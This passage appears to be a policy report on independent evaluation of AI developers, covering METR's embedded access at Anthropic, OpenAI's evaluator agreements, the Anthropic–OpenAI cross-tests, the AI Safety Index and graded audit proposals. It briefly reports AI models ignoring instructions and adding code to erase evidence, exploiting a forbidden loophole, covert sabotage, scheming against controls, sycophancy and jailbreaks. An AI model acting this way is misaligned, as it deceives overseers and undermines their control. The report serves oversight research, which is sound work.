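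METR also knew more about some companies than others. It drew on David Rein's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which a member of Anthropic's staff had arranged separately. Wiblin warned readers not to conclude that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable, since it was just the first company to invite an outsider to run such a test. If readers ignored that warning, a company could damage its reputation by giving an assessor better access.

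The incidents create a similar problem, because the company with the fewest is not necessarily the safest. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* names the developer in some of them. In one, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence. In another, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after a programmer had told it not to.

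Two invented companies show why that would be a mistake. Alder's agents seriously misbehave 10 times in a month, and its monitoring catches 80% of the cases, so it reports 8 incidents. Hazel's agents misbehave 30 times, but its monitoring catches only 20%, so it reports 6, fewer than Alder despite three times as much misbehaviour. The comparison is even less reliable if one company uses its agents more than the other, because 10 cases in a million tasks is a much better record than 10 in a thousand.

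An assessor could remove some of this unevenness by giving every model the same tasks, budget and number of attempts, as AISI does in its cyber tests. Records of internal use are harder to standardise. The assessor would have to ask each company for the same records from the same period, estimate how many incidents that company's monitoring missed, and report incidents as a rate.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

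OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a more direct comparison the year before. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They relaxed some of the filters outside the models for these tests, and published their results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In its largest test, an agent built on Claude played users and created simulated situations, working from 250 starting prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations without seeing which model it was scoring, except in the rare cases where a model identified itself.

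Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any of the models. Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, such as agreeing too much with the user.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were generally good at following a system's built-in instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared weaker than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

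A company's tests may suit its own models. Anthropic built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well the models worked with Anthropic's software, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns.

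A test can also be unfair to the developer that made it. In one of its tests, OpenAI reused prompts that human testers had developed to fool OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but it might have failed against attacks designed for Claude.

Both companies anticipated this objection and said they were not trying to make precise comparisons. They wanted to find out which kinds of bad behaviour each model was capable of, and one clear example is enough for that, even if the test is unfair. This reply works for the failures they found but doesn't help much with any they missed, because a model that struggles with unfamiliar software might misbehave more once it is working properly.

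A ranking would also have depended on how the companies scored the results. In OpenAI's tests for made-up answers, Claude refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and got more wrong. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 12 correctly and gets 18 wrong, while another refuses 10, answers 45 correctly and gets 45 wrong. The first model ranks higher if the tester counts wrong answers, but lower if the tester counts correct ones.

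The tests mostly measured behaviour rather than ability, and neither company examined the other's threshold decisions. METR later gave little weight to such tests when it judged motive for the Frontier Risk Report.

Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and each company knows its own models best. It thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to extend to other developers. OpenAI suggested standardising the testing software, and thought government institutes could be particularly useful for this. Both suggestions would make the tests depend less on goodwill between two rivals.

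### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranks nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew about. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

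| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
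| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

An A is worth 4.0, so even the highest-scoring company is far below the maximum. The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

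Some gaps in the table are small enough that a change in one expert's grade could close them. If four experts grade a domain and one changes a C to a B, the domain score rises by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. That is four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but closing the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would take about nine such changes. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

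The Index's overall score isn't a good guide to threshold determinations, because it gives equal weight to very different domains. It covers watermarking, military contracts and whistleblowing policies as well as tests for dangerous abilities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, the domain closest to threshold determinations, even though Anthropic came first overall.

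The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. The five companies that answered took the top five of the nine places. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not submit a response, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the experts weighted those indicators equally, answering could add at most 0.07 to a company's overall score, which is too little to lift xAI above Z.ai. The larger effect is probably indirect, because experts can't give credit for work they don't know about, though companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

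Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* explains. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey. The missing response explains why the experts had little information from the company, but it doesn't answer the objection about open models. Some safeguards that work on a company's own servers can't protect a model once people have downloaded it. But openness alone can't explain why Mistral came last, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models and all scored higher.

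A more serious objection, which also applies to the top-ranked companies, is that the grades depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little may get the same grade as one that barely tests them. The institute defends its approach by arguing that making safety practices visible and comparable puts pressure on companies to improve them.

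The pressure may well influence things that outsiders can see, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. It has less influence on the quality of a determination. Experts who read only public documents could not have known how close Anthropic was to a doubling in August.

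## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, and can therefore see figures left out of public reports. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff this access and waived its right to veto their findings. OpenAI had promised something similar in September, but the four agreements it announced in November are narrower, and none covers its safety threshold decisions.

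### From the September pledges to the October agreement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September, as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would adopt the idea too. A Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

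Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking in private for strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from seeing and comparing the evidence at two developers.

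Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more open in the talks. METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October, and Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the next day.

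### What METR asked for and what it got

CNA reports that the six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

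| METR's proposal | Reported terms at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR |
| Timely publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings |
| Openness about limits on access | METR will describe its scope, access and other limitations |
| Openness about redactions | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed |

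METR got most of what it wanted on openness, but the reported terms don't guarantee private interviews or set a deadline for publication. Without a deadline, an argument about redactions could last until the company has moved on to a stronger model.

CNA describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them among the things Anthropic may remove from a publication. METR would much prefer redaction to having no access, because it could still consider the information when forming its conclusions. Architecture is probably the most important of the three for judging risk, because a design change could explain a jump in ability or make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

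### Anthropic's three tiers

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which also differ in what the evaluator can publish.

| Tier | Information | Right to publish | Anthropic's redaction right | Occupant in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Approval covers the whole report | SecureBio |
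| Second | More than in the first tier | No approval needed | Yes, but evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | No approval needed | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge redactions publicly | METR |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

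SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so the evaluator with the weakest right to publish is covering the subject with the least public evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives outside reviewers of risk reports a broader right to publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

Anthropic has a reason to give new evaluators limited access and limited freedom to publish at first. A group that doesn't yet know how the company's models and tests work could misread them or reveal something dangerous. But Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to keep the review mild, because it has to earn its independence while Anthropic can still block its work.

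### What readers can infer from a veto or a redaction

Suppose an evaluator completes 100 assessments, 80 reassuring and 20 alarming, and the developers secretly veto 15 of the alarming reports. The public sees 85 reports, 5 of them alarming, and concludes that about 6% of assessments are alarming when the true figure is 20%.

If the evaluator is allowed to announce each assessment when it begins, readers can count the 15 unpublished ones and suspect that most of them were alarming. Developers then have less to gain from vetoing publication, because an unpublished assessment looks bad.

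If the developer can redact reports but not veto them, all 100 conclusions appear, but some of the evidence may not. A report might rate a model as low risk and describe two weak tests. If the evaluator can't disclose redactions, readers don't know whether it relied only on those two tests or also had ten better ones. If it can say that the developer removed evidence, and whether the conclusion depends on that evidence, readers know how much they are taking on trust. A right to dispute redactions also lets the evaluator say whether it thinks the developer was protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment.

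How much a redaction right matters depends on what it covers. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a developer that had given up its veto could still use a clause like that to remove most of a report, including conclusions that rest on internal facts. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow may matter more than its promise not to veto, though METR's first report under the agreement will be a better test. The acceleration assessment that METR published on 5 November isn't such a test, because METR and Anthropic had agreed its broader redaction terms separately.

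Even with these rights, readers can't see what an evaluator decided not to write. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but The Indian Express reports that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

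### OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood

OpenAI tried a form of embedding before either chief executive made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities.

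OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. These terms were stricter than some of METR's earlier arrangements and than the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October. Readers of the summary can learn that the system had weaknesses, but not how serious they appeared in the full report. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

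Keeping the details secret is reasonable, because a precise description of a hole in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it or teach a future model to do so. This risk doesn't explain why the evaluators could not say whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

Even so, three weeks on site gave them far more time than the Hugging Face investigation did. METR and Redwood first planned that investigation as two days at OpenAI, but it grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records. This is one of the better arguments for embedding evaluators, because visitors may have to leave before they discover what is missing.

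### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with four organisations. Goodfire, the only one of the four not described earlier, studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Approved employees only, and agreed models and periods |
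| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual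 property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because a document with unfavourable information can also contain trade secrets.

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the fact independently. For example, if an engineer said that a manager had skipped a safety test, Apollo could publish this if it found confirmation in records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If Apollo had no independent confirmation and OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes by staff. However, interviews are most useful for facts that nobody wrote down, which Apollo would struggle to establish by itself.

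Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

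In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of them checks its threshold determinations either. A second Transluce project, which OpenAI and Transluce hope to start in early 2027, would come closest to doing so, because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

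OpenAI can fairly argue that narrow projects are more likely to produce firm findings. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and a team that studies one run closely may catch misbehaviour that a team surveying the whole company would miss. But METR will not be able to compare the two companies, despite working inside both, because it can follow a question through most internal systems at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single run.

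Results will take time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work. Even if that work began on the day of OpenAI's announcement, it would not end before 28 December. Apollo's four months of work would run until at least mid-March 2027.

### Who pays, and who needs whom

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, so it can stay in business even if it loses a developer's goodwill. Donors can have their own interests, such as shares in an AI company, so it matters who they are as well as how much they have committed.

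An evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access. According to its *Featured Research*, METR uses its free access to companies' models for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR could anger Anthropic without financial trouble, but it would lose the internal records that make its work valuable.

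Evaluators set out their own conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers have since signed. The letter asks developers to choose evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. The conditions allow a fixed fee, although an evaluator paid this way might still go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again.

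Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses is other commercial business, so whether it meets the letter's conditions depends on what counts as "significant". Under Anthropic's test, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A very large consultancy can easily pass that test, because it doesn't depend on any single client, and still have a lucrative relationship that a harsh report would endanger. The letter's test is better suited to this case. But the letter isn't a neutral source, since a nonprofit evaluator competes with firms like Accenture for access to developers.

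The conflicts at OpenAI are different. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. Apollo previously helped OpenAI test training methods for preventing scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Apollo knows the subject unusually well, but it might have to report that a method it helped test has failed.

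Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. A developer can get favorable findings without influencing the evaluator by picking a group whose methods rarely detect problems. A company trying to do that would be unlikely to pick METR or Apollo, since both have published unwelcome results, but a less confident company could pick a group with weaker methods.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

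Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

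Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

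The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October and urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to argue the case in public because it generally keeps employment matters private (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant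 breach of trust'*).

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation and the researchers say they never received the details. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who shares secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But if employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, they may say less to evaluators than the rules allow. Wang argued that staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups.

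Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. The dismissals probably don't explain the narrow scope of OpenAI's programme, because Balesni recalls that in his last week there, outside assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access. OpenAI's list of approved employees might reassure the people on it, who can show that they had permission to talk, but it doesn't help an employee who has seen a problem and isn't on the list.

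### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that this comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, whereas large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and warned of "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more positive in the same article, and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

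Krell is right about a general audit. As a rough example, suppose that Anthropic's staff write 2,000 relevant documents a month and six people can read 400 of them carefully. If they choose at random, they have a 20% chance of seeing a serious problem that appears in only one document, and about an 89% chance of seeing one that leaves traces in ten. A small team can therefore find widespread problems but will miss most isolated ones. METR could have an AI model read the rest, but inside Anthropic that model would probably be Claude, whose conduct METR is there to assess.

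The objection is weaker when the team has a specific question to answer. To decide whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress, METR needs the right internal data and enough time with the people who understand it, but it doesn't need to read every incident report. Six people could probably check one or two threshold determinations thoroughly if they didn't also try to monitor the whole company.

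METR did not have enough staff to place teams inside every developer. It had about 35 employees when Barnes discussed its hiring problems, so putting six people inside each of six developers would have taken its entire staff. It would also have had nobody left to rotate in, and bank regulators use rotation to try to stop examiners from growing too close to the bank.

Even a much larger team would lack a bank examiner's powers. A bank must open its books to its regulator, which can also order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish its findings. But US bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so an embedded evaluator may do more than an examiner to inform the public.

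Bank examiners also apply rules that regulators wrote for many banks, so two large banks can't each define adequate capital for themselves. METR's staff will find much better evidence inside Anthropic than in a risk report, but they will still have to judge it against a threshold that Anthropic wrote for itself.

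## Proposals for graded audits and evaluator access

One evaluator may test a model for four days while another examines a company's records for eleven weeks. If both report "low risk", readers have no standard way to tell how much more they should trust the second report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to address this. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that helped found the AI Evaluator Forum. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits.

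### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check on whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information to do both. The check against standards matters because a developer that claims very little gives an auditor little to verify.

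Auditors would examine misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Like METR in its joint assessment of four developers, they would assess the whole company, not just single models, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a model that passes an audit may become more dangerous when the company later connects it to a new tool, and strong protection against misuse of the product does little good if a thief can copy the weights.

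### The four assurance levels

| Level | Duration | Scope | Main access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions of the model, its chain of thought, some internal documents | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems, plus company practices | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathered, but assumes no active deception |
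| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything the company does | All model internals, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Would catch most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Would withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art. Evaluators can already perform AAL-1 audits, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier, because the most capable systems may carry the largest and least understood risks, and an AAL-2 auditor relies much less on the company's word. In January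 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year.

They don't recommend the upper levels yet because nobody can carry them out. Demanding them now would encourage auditors to cut corners.

METR's eleven-week check of Anthropic's pace of research came close to AAL-2 on that single question. It lasted long enough and drew on interviews and internal data, though Anthropic researchers helped to collect and analyse the data. The METR staff now inside Anthropic resemble the embedded auditors that Brundage and colleagues suggest as a simple form of continuous monitoring. But METR's reported terms limit its access to sensitive material such as model architecture, while an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything.

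### One claim, four audits

Suppose a developer claims that its model, Aspen, is below its cyber threshold. Aspen passed three of ten hacking tasks, and the threshold is five. In fact, the developer's account has four faults, each harder to find than the last:

- With better prompts, Aspen passes five tasks.
- The developer ran the whole test three times and reported only the lowest score.
- Its staff use a stronger model, which passes eight tasks and which the developer has not mentioned to anyone outside.
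- The developer has falsified its computing records to hide the training of that stronger model.

| Level | What the auditor could examine | Fault it could find | What it could responsibly conclude if it found no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Aspen itself, using the auditor's own tasks and prompts | The weak prompts | "In three weeks, we found no sign that this version of Aspen reaches the threshold." |
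| AAL-2 | Test logs, release records and the staff who ran the tests | The two unreported scores | "We repeated the developer's tests with similar results, and it followed its release procedure." |
| AAL-3 | Every known model and the company's use of computing power | The stronger internal model | "No model at the company reaches the threshold, provided that nobody has corrupted our monitoring." |
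| AAL-4 | The chips and the monitoring system as well | The falsified records | "No model at the company reaches the threshold, and we would expect to detect an attempt to deceive us." |

The proposal would require each audit report to state its level, because a newspaper could report a conclusion at any level as "auditors confirm Aspen is safe". Conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, if the developer gave Aspen new hacking tools, the AAL-1 conclusion would no longer hold.

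Even the AAL-4 auditor hasn't judged whether five tasks is a sensible threshold. If a rival set its threshold at two, the two developers could reach opposite verdicts from identical test results, and flawless audits could confirm both. Brundage and colleagues treat how strict a standard is as separate from the level of assurance, and acknowledge that existing regulation contains few substantive standards to audit against. Their scale would let readers compare how thoroughly outsiders had checked two claims, but the claims could still mean different things.

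### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need

The hardest problem is showing that the company has left nothing out. One approach, compute accounting, traces what the company did with its computing power. Suppose its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the auditor can trace 85 of them to known models. If a dangerous model takes 10 units to train, the company could have trained one with the other 15. The auditor would have to trace more than 90 units to rule that out.

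Compute accounting can miss dangerous acts that need almost no computing power, such as an employee switching off a safeguard or carrying a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal what an auditor has missed.

Auditors also need ways to verify facts without seeing confidential information. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company show, for example, that a model came from an approved training run without revealing the data or the weights. These proofs currently take too much computation to be practical for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried another method, in which protected hardware hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. They have tried it only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

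Finally, the upper levels need continuous monitoring. A data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, could allow a data centre to report its activity continuously without giving outsiders a way into its systems. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

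### How much access an evaluator needs

An assurance level describes how far readers can rely on a conclusion. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify what a developer gives an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the three into Access Levels, which they intend to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

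| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions, read the chain of thought, switch filters on or off, use a version that doesn't refuse | The safeguards, the system prompt and brief statements about the developer's test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train the model on the evaluator's data and see the probability of each token in its answers | Also the developer's detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
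| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

SecureBio's four days with Astra and METR's ten with Claude Opus 5.5 were both too short for AL1, whatever else the evaluators received.

Deeper access can make results more precise. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, and the model has a 50% chance of choosing the right answer to each. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, the standard error of the score is:

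$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

The score will therefore often be five percentage points too high or too low by chance. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read the 50% directly and avoid this error. This access helps most with short answers. In a long hacking task, success depends on thousands of steps, so the evaluator still has to run the whole attempt.

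Training the model can matter more for a threshold decision. An evaluator who trains it on suitable examples may bring out an ability that prompting alone would miss, which gives a better estimate of what someone could do with stolen weights.

The same access creates security risks. An evaluator could use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design, and leaked training examples could show criminals how to remove safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and having evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site. They think these precautions make AL2 clearly feasible for companies. They are more cautious about AL3 because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

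They are probably right about AL2, since companies had already given outsiders several of its elements separately. Their argument that other industries manage similar risks is weaker for AL3, because a bank can change its passwords after a leak, while a developer can't recall a stolen model.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Precise output probabilities can save an evaluator some time because fewer samples are needed. But a full description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers), and complete access to the model is of limited use to an evaluator who has only three days.

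Proposals also define access terms differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are computed, in the black-box access of an AAL-1 audit. Charnock and colleagues classify logits as grey-box access, even though the two papers came out in the same month and share two authors. A developer that promises evaluators "black-box access" could therefore easily mean something different from what they expect.

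### When developers think outside assessment is appropriate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member companies use, or might use, outside assessors for three purposes. In confirmation, assessors repeat the developer's tests or check its reasoning. In robustness assessments, they test the model with their own methods. In supplementation, they contribute expertise, for example by designing a biology test for the developer's staff to run. A system card that mentions "third-party experts" could refer to any of these, but supplementation gives little independent evidence about whether the developer reached the right verdict.

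The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, or when its safeguards are new. For example, if a developer reports that a model falls just below an AI research threshold, it could be useful for an outsider to repeat the tests for that threshold. Limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold.

This is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators, but it relies on the developer to know how close the model is to the threshold. If poor elicitation had given Aspen a score of one out of ten, Aspen would have received the lightest outside check, even though a thorough check would have revealed the most in that case. Requiring AAL-1 at every frontier developer would partly protect against this, because an auditor would test the model whatever score the developer reported.

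The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want access to grow with the level of assurance until the auditor can look at anything. The Forum also lets sufficiently independent internal teams do some robustness assessments, but Brundage and colleagues don't accept such internal assessments as credible assurance. Both say evaluators lack common standards, and the Forum acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare.

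### Checking whether a company follows its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

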